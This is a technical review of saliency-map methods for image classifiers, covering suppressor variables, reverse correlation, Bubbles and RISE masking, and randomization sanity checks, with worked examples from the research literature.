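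Their small demonstration has three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is a disturbance. The right answer is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best model removes $d$ by multiplying $x_1 - x_3$ by $x_2 + x_3$. If $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 0.5$, the gradient of this product is $(2, 1, -1)$. According to their derivation, PatternLocal returns a multiple of $(2, 1, 0)$.

Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any local weighting that depends only on distance, but their proof uses the covariances of the *whole* dataset. Restricting the data to a small neighbourhood changes the covariances. In the heartbeat example with Gaussian sources, a bell-shaped weighting of width $h$ gives a local pattern proportional to

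$$\left(1,\ -\frac{1}{1+h^2}\right).$$

With a width of 3 this is $(1, -0.1)$, close to the ordinary pattern. With a width of 0.5 it is $(1, -0.8)$, close to the gradient. In a very small neighbourhood the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so too little correlation remains to cancel the suppressor's weight. The width therefore partly determines whether the map shows what the model uses or which inputs carry information.

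In the benchmark experiments, the researchers chose the width and other settings by comparing maps with the known answers on a separate set of images. They tuned any settings the rival methods had in the same way. PatternLocal generally did best on the two-figure and moving-figure problems, though the edge detectors matched or beat it on moving figures with smoothed backgrounds. When the researchers fixed the signal strength in the two-figure problem and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise, every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is better evidence than the original comparison that correlations themselves lower the other methods' scores.

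The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were less clear. One measure was how far, on average, the importance in a map would have to move to reach the lesions, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image. On the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients, scoring 0.166 compared with 0.101. In areas with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102, compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, though the figure for integrated gradients varied greatly between scans. Part of the problem is that PatternLocal scored whole patches, which didn't follow the outlines of the lesions.

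Someone explaining a real diagnosis has no known answers to use when choosing the width. The method also needs representative training data near the image and works best when the images are aligned, as medical scans often are.

### Whether a map should show the suppressor

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that maps which mark suppressors mislead people about the world. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline, so a saliency map will mark age as important. A doctor may then wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease, or may know that it doesn't and distrust a model that is working properly.

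But leaving age out of the map would misrepresent the model, because the prediction changes if a nurse enters the wrong age. Likewise, if the heartbeat electrode comes loose and records unrelated noise of the same variance, the decoder's mean squared error rises from 0 to 2, which the pattern $(1, 0)$ does not indicate. Psychophysicists also don't regard weight on an uninformative part of a stimulus as a false positive. In Ahumada's two-line experiment, the weight on the line that never moved was the interesting finding.

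Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. Their example has the same structure as the heartbeat one. The model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and they say that intervening on the suppressor wouldn't change the output. As with the shadow in the opening section, that's true if the intervention changes the heartbeat itself, but changing only the heartbeat electrode's reading would change the output.

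The template (or, for a non-linear model, the gradient) shows how the output would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same, so it should include the suppressor. The pattern shows which inputs tend to be high or low when the output is high, given the correlations in a particular dataset. Neither map is computed from the correct answers, so neither directly shows which inputs are informative about them.

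Haufe and colleagues agree that no single explanation suits everyone. One of their examples, a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute, shows why both maps can be needed. Suppose applicants' test scores equal their ability plus a group difference unrelated to ability. The model subtracts this difference from the score, just as the decoder subtracts the heartbeat. The template is $(1, -1)$, so changing the group recorded for an applicant changes that applicant's prediction. Across all applicants, however, the predictions are uncorrelated with group, which is why the pattern is $(1, 0)$. If the company removed group from the inputs, an applicant's recorded group could no longer affect the prediction, but the predictions would correlate with group.

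## Noise and random masks applied to trained models

Borji and Lin ran an early and unusually broad trial of reverse correlation on trained models. Besides the network that separates 1s from 7s, they trained a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across an image, to recognise all ten handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of new digits correctly. They then fed it a million images of white noise and averaged the images it gave each label.

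The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When Borji and Lin fed all ten averages back to the network, it gave each the expected label except the average for 8, which it labelled 2.

To find out how much information the averages carried, the researchers used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten averages, pixel by pixel, and chose the label with the largest total. They did the same for logistic regression, a simpler model that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. The model itself classified 92.46% of new digits correctly, but its noise averages did not look like digits.

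| Templates | Test digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Averaged noise from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Averaged noise from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Guessing would score 10%, so both sets of noise averages contain information about the digits. The unrecognisable set, from logistic regression, scored almost twice as high as the convolutional network's set and was also better at predicting its own model's answers. Because the convolutional network is nearly always right, its noise averages can agree with it on only 25% to 27% of the test digits. The same reasoning puts the agreement for logistic regression between 40% and 55%.

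Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. The averages are weak evidence for this because, used as templates, they miss about three quarters of the network's answers. The average training images also look like digits and make better templates, although computing them doesn't involve a model.

Adding a map to an image tests the map's influence more directly. When the image was half digit and half noise average, the model gave it the noise average's label 10.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With 80% noise average and 20% digit, the rate rose to 21.4%. With the average training image in place of the noise average, also at 80%, the rate was 99.4%.

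The method did better at finding a planted flaw. Borji and Lin marked half of the 0s in a training set with a small cross in the top-left corner and relabelled them as 1s. The resulting network classified clean digits almost perfectly, but classified 0s with the cross as 1s. Its noise averages showed a strong patch where the cross had been, while the average gradient of its training loss over real digits showed only a slight one.

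The two maps differ, even though a noise average is itself an averaged gradient, because they average over different images and measure different responses. When a network classifies a real digit with near certainty, the loss gradient at that image is close to zero, which probably explains the fainter patch.

### Why white noise is a poor probe

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the noise averages no longer resembled the objects. Using them as templates classified 23.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 28.7% using the average training images.

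One problem is that a network may hardly ever give some labels to noise. Suppose a class score is normally distributed over noise images, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network gives the label only if the score exceeds 5. Only about three noise images in ten million will receive the label, so a million images will probably produce none. If we first add a faint picture that raises the average score to 2.5, about 6,200 images in a million will receive the label. Even with digits, two of Borji and Lin's other networks never labelled a noise image as a 1.

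White noise is also unlike anything in the network's training data. By Stein's lemma, the map describes the network's average gradient over the noise images. Training on photographs does little to control this gradient, and the gradient near a photograph may be quite different. More trials make the map more precise but don't solve this problem.

Adding noise to a suitable picture keeps the stimuli closer to the training images. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, a face-recognition network and human observers classified the same gender-neutral face, overlaid with wavy noise, as male or female. Their responses produced one classification image for the network and one for the humans. Every stimulus at least roughly resembled a face, but the maps describe decisions about noisy versions of that one face and may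 not apply to others.

### Noise with shapes of its own

Borji and Lin also tried to make the noise more natural. They described each training image as a mixture of Gabor patches, which are small striped patterns of different sizes and orientations. They then found the combinations of patches that varied most across the images and added random amounts of these combinations together to make noise images. With a million of these noise images, the accuracy of the digit templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, but accuracy for the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 23.7% to 21.7%.

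They used the structured noise from CIFAR-10 to test seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet152, a network with 152 layers, gave the best result. Its templates correctly labelled 90 of 50,000 photographs (0.18%), compared with about 50 expected from guessing. ResNet152 assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the classes. Two other networks put every noise image into a single class.

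Borji and Lin blame the number of samples and the resolution, because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were trained on 224 by 224 images. Both explanations are plausible, but the result also shows that a network won't necessarily respond to noise as it does to photographs, even when the noise has some of their structure.

Structured noise also limits what a map can show. The digit images had 784 pixels, but their noise varied along only 250 independent directions. The experiment did not test the other 534, so the map would not show whether an observer relied on any of them.

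In the simplest case, two pixels always brighten and darken together. An observer who uses only the first pixel and an observer who uses only the second will give identical answers on every trial, and both will produce the map $(1, 1)$. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix can't correct this, because the covariance matrix has no inverse when two pixels are perfectly correlated. Even an observer who answers at random will produce a map made of the noise's patterns, because chance differences between the noise images that got each answer can only be made of those patterns.

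Borji and Lin also generated stimuli with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their training images. They stopped the training early so that the images contained only faint digits, and about 100 stimuli were enough to produce a recognisable map. Fewer trials were needed largely because the stimuli already contained digits. Any classifier that can read faint digits will sort them into 0s, 1s and so on, and the average of each group will look like a digit whichever pixels the classifier used.

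### The Bubbles method

Instead of adding noise to a picture, an experimenter can hide most of it. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced a method that reveals random patches and records which ones lead to correct answers. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied it to photographs of faces as follows:

1. Split a photograph into six layers, from coarse to fine detail, and leave the coarsest layer visible throughout.
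2. Cover each of the other layers with a mid-grey mask that has soft-edged holes, or "bubbles", in random places.
3. Add the layers together, show the result and record whether the person's answer is correct.
4. Adjust the number of bubbles to keep the person at about 75% correct.
5. For each location, divide the sum of the masks on correct trials by the sum of the masks on all trials.

With simple holes that either show a location or hide it, the last step gives the proportion of correct answers among the trials on which the location was visible. A location that makes no difference scores 0.75, and locations that helped score higher.

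Bonnar and colleagues showed the same 20 pictures to 45 students. A third identified the person, a third judged gender and a third decided whether the face was expressive. They needed an average of 33 bubbles for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. In the finest layer, the useful areas were the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, the eye on the left of the picture for gender, and the mouth for expression. Since all three groups saw the same pictures, these differences must come from the tasks or from the people doing them.

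### The dispute over Bubbles

Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what the method recovers from a linear observer who has to tell two pictures apart. If $T$ is the template and $I_X$ and $I_Y$ are the pictures, the expected result for an unbiased observer is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[B] = u + v\;b * b * \big[T \odot (I_X - I_Y)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the shape of a bubble, $*$ stands for blurring, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. The map is therefore the template multiplied by the difference between the pictures, then blurred twice with the bubble.

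Suppose an observer with the template $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ has to tell apart two pictures that differ only in the first pixel. Revealing the second pixel pushes the decision in the same direction for both pictures, so it makes a correct answer more likely for one and less likely for the other. These effects cancel, and the Bubbles map marks only the first pixel. A classification image would show both weights. If the observer is linear, an experimenter can calculate the Bubbles map from the classification image, but can't calculate the classification image from the Bubbles map.

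Their other objection was that hiding most of a picture can change how people do the task. They tested this with four discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face inwards, people see the corners and edges of a square that isn't there. Slightly rotating the discs makes the square look fat or thin, and observers had to say which. In a control condition, all the wedges faced the same way, so no square appeared.

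In earlier experiments with white noise, people used only one disc in the control condition, whereas the three observers in the Bubbles experiment used two or three. Murray and Gold reasonably concluded that people had switched to whichever piece was visible on each trial. With white noise, the maps for the illusory square also had weight in the empty gaps between the discs, along the square's imaginary edges. A Bubbles map can't show this, because uncovering a blank area doesn't change the stimulus.

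Gosselin and Schyns replied that the linear model was too limited to be a basis for rules about research on recognition. They also proposed recovering the template by using bubbles of one pixel and dividing the map by the difference between the pictures. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, pointed out that this fails wherever the pictures are the same, and that people often use such places. Where the difference is small, the division greatly magnifies sampling error.

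Gosselin and Schyns reported an experiment in which people appeared to use roughly the same strategy to identify faces under Bubbles and white noise. Murray and Gold questioned the analysis. They added that a task in which Bubbles doesn't change people's strategy can't show that it never does, and the disc experiment had already given an example where it did.

Later evidence suggests that Bubbles may be relatively trustworthy for faces. In *When less is more*, Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) found that people who were better with whole faces tended to need fewer bubbles, with a correlation of −0.79, or −0.72 after controlling for general visual and cognitive ability. This makes it unlikely that Bubbles measures an unrelated skill. But people who are good at recognising whole faces could also be good at recognising isolated parts, so the correlation doesn't prove that they use the same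 parts in both cases.

Murray and Gold's mathematical objection is sound for linear observers, and their experiment shows that the problem with strategies can occur. Bubbles is still a good way to find out which parts of a picture help someone answer correctly when most of it is hidden.

### RISE as Bubbles for networks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed almost the same procedure for image networks. They multiply a photograph $I$ by thousands of random masks $M$, record the network's score $f$ for a class each time, and average the masks with the scores as weights. For masks that either show a pixel or hide it, the resulting map is

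$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\;\big|\;M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the importance RISE assigns to pixel $\lambda$ as the model's mean prediction when that pixel is included. If we replace the model's score with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, this mean becomes the Bubbles ratio. The RISE paper, by Petsiuk and colleagues, doesn't cite Gosselin and Schyns, who introduced Bubbles.

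Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is kept with probability one half. The grid is then enlarged smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels and shifted by a random amount. The experiments used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a network assigned the label "cow" to a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

The methods differ in two small ways. Gosselin and Schyns's Bubbles method adjusts the number of bubbles to keep the observer at a chosen accuracy, whereas RISE always hides about half of the picture. RISE also divides by the *expected* sum of the masks at each pixel, whereas Bubbles divides by the actual sum. If a network's score were always 0.8, the Bubbles ratio would be exactly 0.8 everywhere. With 4,000 all-or-nothing masks, the RISE map would vary from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of about 0.013,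 because some pixels happened to appear more often. Dividing by the actual sum would remove this error with negligible extra computation.

Murray and Gold's objection about the template applies to RISE as well. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and hidden pixels take the value $c$, the map is

$$S(\lambda) = \text{constant} + (1-p)\,w_\lambda\,(x_\lambda - c),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a pixel stays visible. RISE uses black, so $c = 0$, and the map is gradient times input plus a constant. A pixel that already has the fill colour looks irrelevant however large its weight, just as the gaps between the discs did.

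In this example, the image is a black 7 on white paper, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. A model's score for "7" falls by 1 when an ink pixel changes from black to white, and rises by 0.5 when a paper pixel makes the same change. The table shows how far each pixel's value in the map is above the constant when $p$ is one half.

| Fill colour | Ink pixel | Paper pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.25 |
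| Mid-grey | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| White | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and picture, but which pixel seems to matter depends on the fill colour. Each row correctly describes the effect of hiding pixels with its fill colour.

The colour used to fill masked areas can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Their smooth masks avoid sharp edges, but large dark areas remain. Sometimes the fill follows an earlier experiment. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested classifiers that used the layers of an image network on objects visible through 40 bubbles in a black mask, to match an experiment on rats.

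The fill also complicates comparisons between methods. Petsiuk and colleagues used a removal test like the one on breast scans in the opening section, in which lower scores are better. For ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity and gradients, 0.123. But the test turns pixels black, as RISE does when making its maps. LIME also used only 1,000 samples, while RISE used 8,000 masks. The results show that RISE is good at predicting the effect of black patches, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict the effect of other changes.

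### Whether a network can change its strategy

Masking can change which inputs control a trained network's output, even though the weights stay the same throughout the test. Suppose a model's output is the stronger of two clues, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and an image has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, because a small change to the weaker clue has no effect.

If random masks hide each clue half the time, the average score is 0.725. The average is 1 when the first clue is visible and 0.95 when the second is visible. The map therefore shows the clues as almost equally important, at 0.275 and 0.225 above the overall average. This resembles the disc experiment, in which Bubbles maps marked several discs although people normally used one.

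Hiding one clue at a time gives a different answer. The score falls by 0.1 without the first clue and doesn't fall at all without the second. *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus* describes using both approaches on a network that recognises emotions, covering parts of a face with a grey patch and revealing parts through bubbles, and treats them as addressing essentially the same question. The two approaches can disagree when clues can replace each other, as in the two-clue example.

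Murray and Gold proposed a gentler mask for human observers that also works for networks. It multiplies each pixel by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of, say, 0.1, instead of hiding pixels, so the whole picture stays visible. By Stein's lemma, relating these multipliers to the response gives an average of gradient times input. For the two clues, the result is about $(0.77, 0.21)$, which is much closer to what controls the response to the intact image. However, the black parts of a picture still score zero.

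### Discriminative and represented information

Researchers have also used additive noise and bubbles to study a digit network, a classifier that separates speech from music, and one that identifies sleep stages from recordings of the body's electrical activity. They distinguished *discriminative* information, the parts of the input that most influence the decision, from *represented* information, the features most typical of each category. The resulting features were easy to interpret in all three cases.

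It is useful to distinguish typical from discriminative information because a feature can be typical of one class without separating it from another. For a network trained to classify all ten digits, a slanted stem may be typical of a 7, and noise that contains one may make the network more likely to answer "7" than "3". But the stem is of little use for telling a 7 from a 1. Someone who wants to know why the network chose 7 over 1 needs discriminative information, even if a picture of a whole 7 is easier to recognise.

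Reverse correlation also has the advantage of not needing gradients. The sleep-stage classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees that compare inputs with thresholds. Its output changes in steps, and its gradient is zero between them, so SmoothGrad would return a blank map where reverse correlation would not, as with the yes/no observer earlier.

### Noise in features instead of pixels

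Experimenters who can generate realistic stimuli can vary meaningful features directly. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on computer-generated faces of 2,000 imaginary people, and it identified more than 99.9% of the test images correctly. They then added noise to the parameters that controlled either the three-dimensional shape or the surface texture of two of the faces.

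The network recognised every face when the shape varied. When the texture varied by a similar amount, its performance dropped by about 55%. Even with five times as much variation in shape, it identified 97% of the distorted versions of one face and 94% of those of the other as the original person, although many looked grotesque. According to earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues, people notice such changes in shape but see much the same person when the texture varies.

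They also measured how strongly each point on the face was related to the network's response. For one face, the response depended on the shape of the jaw, mouth and forehead, among other features, and for the other, on the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. The same features mattered from all five viewing angles. Pixel noise would make this hard to discover, because the jaw falls on different pixels when the head turns. But the approach needs a good generator and can't reveal reliance on anything the generator doesn't vary, such as the background.

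Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, used features from a network trained to recognise objects. On each trial, they chose random values for 1,024 features and adjusted an image to roughly match them. The images looked like jumbled textures and parts of objects. Participants wrote down what they saw, and the researchers related the meanings of those words to the features. The researchers could then generate a picture for almost any word.

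Reconstructing each concept that people could recognise took an average of 37 trials, compared with 20,000 in an earlier experiment that used pixel noise to recover the letter S. The average slightly understates the number needed for a single concept, because trials about one concept also helped to reconstruct others with related meanings.

Such rich stimuli could easily have produced convincing pictures by themselves. To check, Caplette and Turk-Browne shuffled the responses between trials and generated pictures from the shuffled data. They then asked new participants to name the pictures. For 35 of 45 concepts, the new participants gave the correct word to the real picture more often than to any of its three shuffled versions. The original participants' responses had therefore contributed much of the recognisable content.

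They repeated the procedure using the network's three most likely labels as its responses. The resulting pictures often looked like blurrier or unidentifiable versions of the human ones. To compare the underlying features, they split each set of data in half. The halves correlated at 0.85 for the network and 0.56 for people. If the network and people relied on the same features, their data should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.56} = 0.69$, but the correlation was only 0.46 to 0.49. Part of the gap may be because people could write any word, while the network had to choose from 1,000 labels.

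Reverse correlation could also be applied to models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests several of these models as observers, using noise filtered to contain only certain levels of detail, and measures how much contrast each model needs to detect a pattern. It uses 25 independent noise samples for each combination of contrast and detail, but it doesn't relate individual samples to the answers, so it gives no template. A reverse-correlation experiment could use a similar setup, but it would need far more queries and a record of each noise sample and its answer. The results could also depend on the wording of the question, because a different prompt could change which parts of the picture the model relies on.

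## Maps that depend little on the model

If an observer answers at random, the noise in a reverse-correlation experiment averages out and leaves a blank map. Many saliency methods, however, use the picture as well as the network to make the map, so they can produce a crisp outline of a digit or a bird even when the network has learned nothing about either.

A *randomization test* can detect this. The researcher uses randomization to break the relation of interest, repeats the analysis and compares the result with the original. Adebayo and colleagues devised two such tests.

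### Random weights and shuffled labels

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps for the same images at each step. Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs, took 17 steps to randomise completely. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the rest intact.

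In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3. They trained a new network on these images until it gave the assigned label to more than 95% of them. A large network can do this by memorising the images, but this one did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels.

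They used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels' scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, contrast and pattern of small windows. The fourth, HOG similarity, compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. When they compared real maps with pure noise, all four measures were close to zero.

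| Method | Weights replaced from the top down | Training labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline persists, but signs change almost at once | Signs change, but outline persists |
| Guided backpropagation | Little change until the lower layers are replaced | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

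SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, behaved like guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues first reported that guided backpropagation maps didn't change at all, however many layers were randomized. They later corrected this. The maps are insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts them. Even so, the map from a completely randomized network looks very much like the input image.

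The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on the measure. As the weights were replaced, the rank correlation of the absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity all stayed high, and the bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several steps. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM's result is also less clear than it appears in the table, because its maps changed about as little by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

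### Why the outline of a digit survives

Multiplication explains the result for gradient times input. Take a row of five pixels, $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$, in which the two middle pixels belong to a white stroke on a black background. Suppose the trained network's gradient is $(2, -1, 3, -2, 1)$ and the random network's is $(-1, 2, -1, 4, 3)$. The two maps are

$$(0, 0, 3, -2, 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0, 0, -1, 4, 0).$$

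The gradients have nothing in common, but both maps show the stroke, since zero times any gradient is zero.

This is enough to reproduce the split between the two rank correlations. Suppose white strokes cover a proportion $q$ of an otherwise black image, and multiply the image by two unrelated random gradients. With many pixels, the expected rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is

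$$\frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q) + q^2}.$$

If the strokes cover a fifth of the image, the rank correlation is 0.98 when signs are ignored and zero when they are kept, because keeping them puts the blank pixels in the middle of the ranking and the stroke pixels randomly on either side. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying images by random vectors, and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly blank.

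Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same property, since it multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. The effect is weaker in photographs because they have few completely black areas.

The outline isn't exactly an error, since painting a black pixel black has no effect in any model. For the same reason, the blank areas contain no information about what the network has learned. Showing only absolute values loses more information, because the discarded signs do depend on the network.

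### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so its insensitivity needs another explanation. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a small network with random weights and proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise.

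The reason is clearest for a single patch of the image, $y$. Each filter $w_i$ computes the weighted sum $w_i \cdot y$ and passes it on if it is positive. The network multiplies each filter's output by a weight $V_i$ and adds the results to get the class score. The gradient is then

$$\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot y > 0} V_i\,w_i ,$$

and guided backpropagation leaves out the terms in which $V_i$ is negative.

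With random weights, the filters are samples of Gaussian noise, and the condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ sorts them as a linear observer with the template $y$ would. As we have already seen, the average of Gaussian noise sorted this way is proportional to the template. Guided backpropagation on an untrained network is therefore in effect a reverse-correlation experiment with the image as the template.

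When all weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, each filter contributes $(0.127, 0.095, 0)$ on average to the guided map for the patch $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. With 1,000 filters, the random error in each pixel's average is only about 0.016. In the plain gradient, positive and negative values of $V_i$ are equally common, so the contributions cancel and leave only noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a good recovery when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

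The same argument explains the correction. The higher layers affect the map only through the weights $V_i$, and once the negative weights are removed, almost any set of positive weights gives a similar map. The lowest filters have more influence because they do the sorting.

Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper random networks. In trained networks the recovery is only partial, because the filters resemble one another more than random ones do, so parts of the image to which few filters respond can disappear from the map. Still, when they used a trained network to compute maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided map remained almost the same whichever class they chose, while the plain gradient changed greatly. A map that hardly depends on the class can't show why the network chose that class over another.

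### Edges without a trained model

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by an edge detector's output, the results closely resembled the maps from these two methods.

They traced part of the resemblance to the design of convolutional networks. These networks apply the same filter everywhere, so a filter's outputs over a uniform area are either all on or all off. The gradient is therefore constant there and can change only near an edge.

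For example, take a long row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 0.1 to 1, and apply the filter $(-1, 3, -1)$ at every position. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the jump, the gradient is 1 at every pixel. At the last dark pixel, the filter gives $0.3 - 0.1 - 1 = -0.8$, so its output is switched off, and the gradient there and at the two neighbouring pixels is $2, -2, 2$. The map marks the edge although nobody has trained the filter. (A filter with only positive weights would never switch off and would give a completely flat map.)

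This gradient accurately describes the untrained network, which is more sensitive near the edge. But someone who sees an object's contours in a map may conclude that the network has learned to recognise the object by them, which the example does not support. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, since the highlighted edges often belong to features that people expect to matter.

Researchers often judge maps by eye. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) review 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants and criticise the common practice of showing a few convincing examples. If a map highlights something unexpected, a viewer can't tell whether the network is relying on the wrong thing or the map is wrong. A plausible map can also mislead, because the network may be relying on the background while the saliency method highlights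 the object.

### The choice of task

A random network's map can resemble a trained network's map even when the saliency method is not at fault. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of the trained network should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore confounds the test, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps.

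Researchers designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. The trained network's guided backpropagation maps for complete digits differed clearly from those of a random network.

In another task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other.

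The last task used pairs of small photographs. One came from a group of five classes that determined the label, such as espresso, and the other from a group the network had to ignore, such as baboon. After training, the network labelled about 77% of new pairs correctly. For the trained network, maps from both methods highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Maps from a random network and from one that hadn't been trained on this task highlighted both.

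These experiments disprove the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The espresso result is hard to explain as image recovery alone, because the baboon has edges too. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and report no similarity scores, so it is hard to tell how reliably the method responds to the model. Their trained and random networks also differed in every layer. Guided backpropagation is known to be sensitive to the lower layers, so the results don't show that it would detect a change confined to the top of a network.

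Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test may be too weak to separate the methods, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation can pass it. That seems right if passing requires only that the map change on *some* task. To explain a particular classifier, a map must respond to differences that matter for that classifier, and a test on a different task can't show that it does.

### Noise passes, and faithful maps can fail

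Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does poorly on tests that randomize the network's weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each input contributed.

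Part of the explanation is that the randomization test rewards noise. The index SSIM for two patches is the product of a term that compares their averages and the term

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the two variances are equal and $C$ is negligible, this term is just the correlation between the patches. It is close to zero for any two unrelated patches, including two patches of random noise, and the test counts low similarity as success.

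Suppose a useless method returns the same picture for every network, but adds fresh noise with nine times the picture's variance. Its maps for two networks will have a correlation of 0.1. A faithful, noise-free method might give a correlation of 0.5 because the two networks respond to some of the same things, so it would score worse than the useless method on a test where lower correlation is better.

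Computing a gradient map again with the same weights gives exactly the same speckle. But the speckle changes completely when the weights change, so it lowers the similarity between the maps from before and after the change as much as fresh noise would.

The other part of the explanation is that randomizing from the top down preserves the lower layers until the end. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, whatever the weights. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. The formula for the blank pixels applies here too. If the lower layers don't respond to 80% of the pixels, and the scores of the rest before and after randomization are completely unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is again 0.98, even though the maps are entirely correct.

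Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16 network and randomized everything above layer 12 with five seeds. Their LRP maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and still left uniform areas such as grass and the surface of a lake unmarked. These uniform areas already had little influence on the activity at layer 12.

Some networks also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $x + h(x)$, randomizing $h$ still leaves $x$. In such a network with 34 layers, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated. Because the function had changed only partly, a faithful map should also change only partly.

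These objections apply mainly to the ranking of methods by how much their maps change. They don't justify a method whose maps stay the same when the network's decisions change completely. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should be sensitive to the model, but they object to using this one test to select or reject methods.

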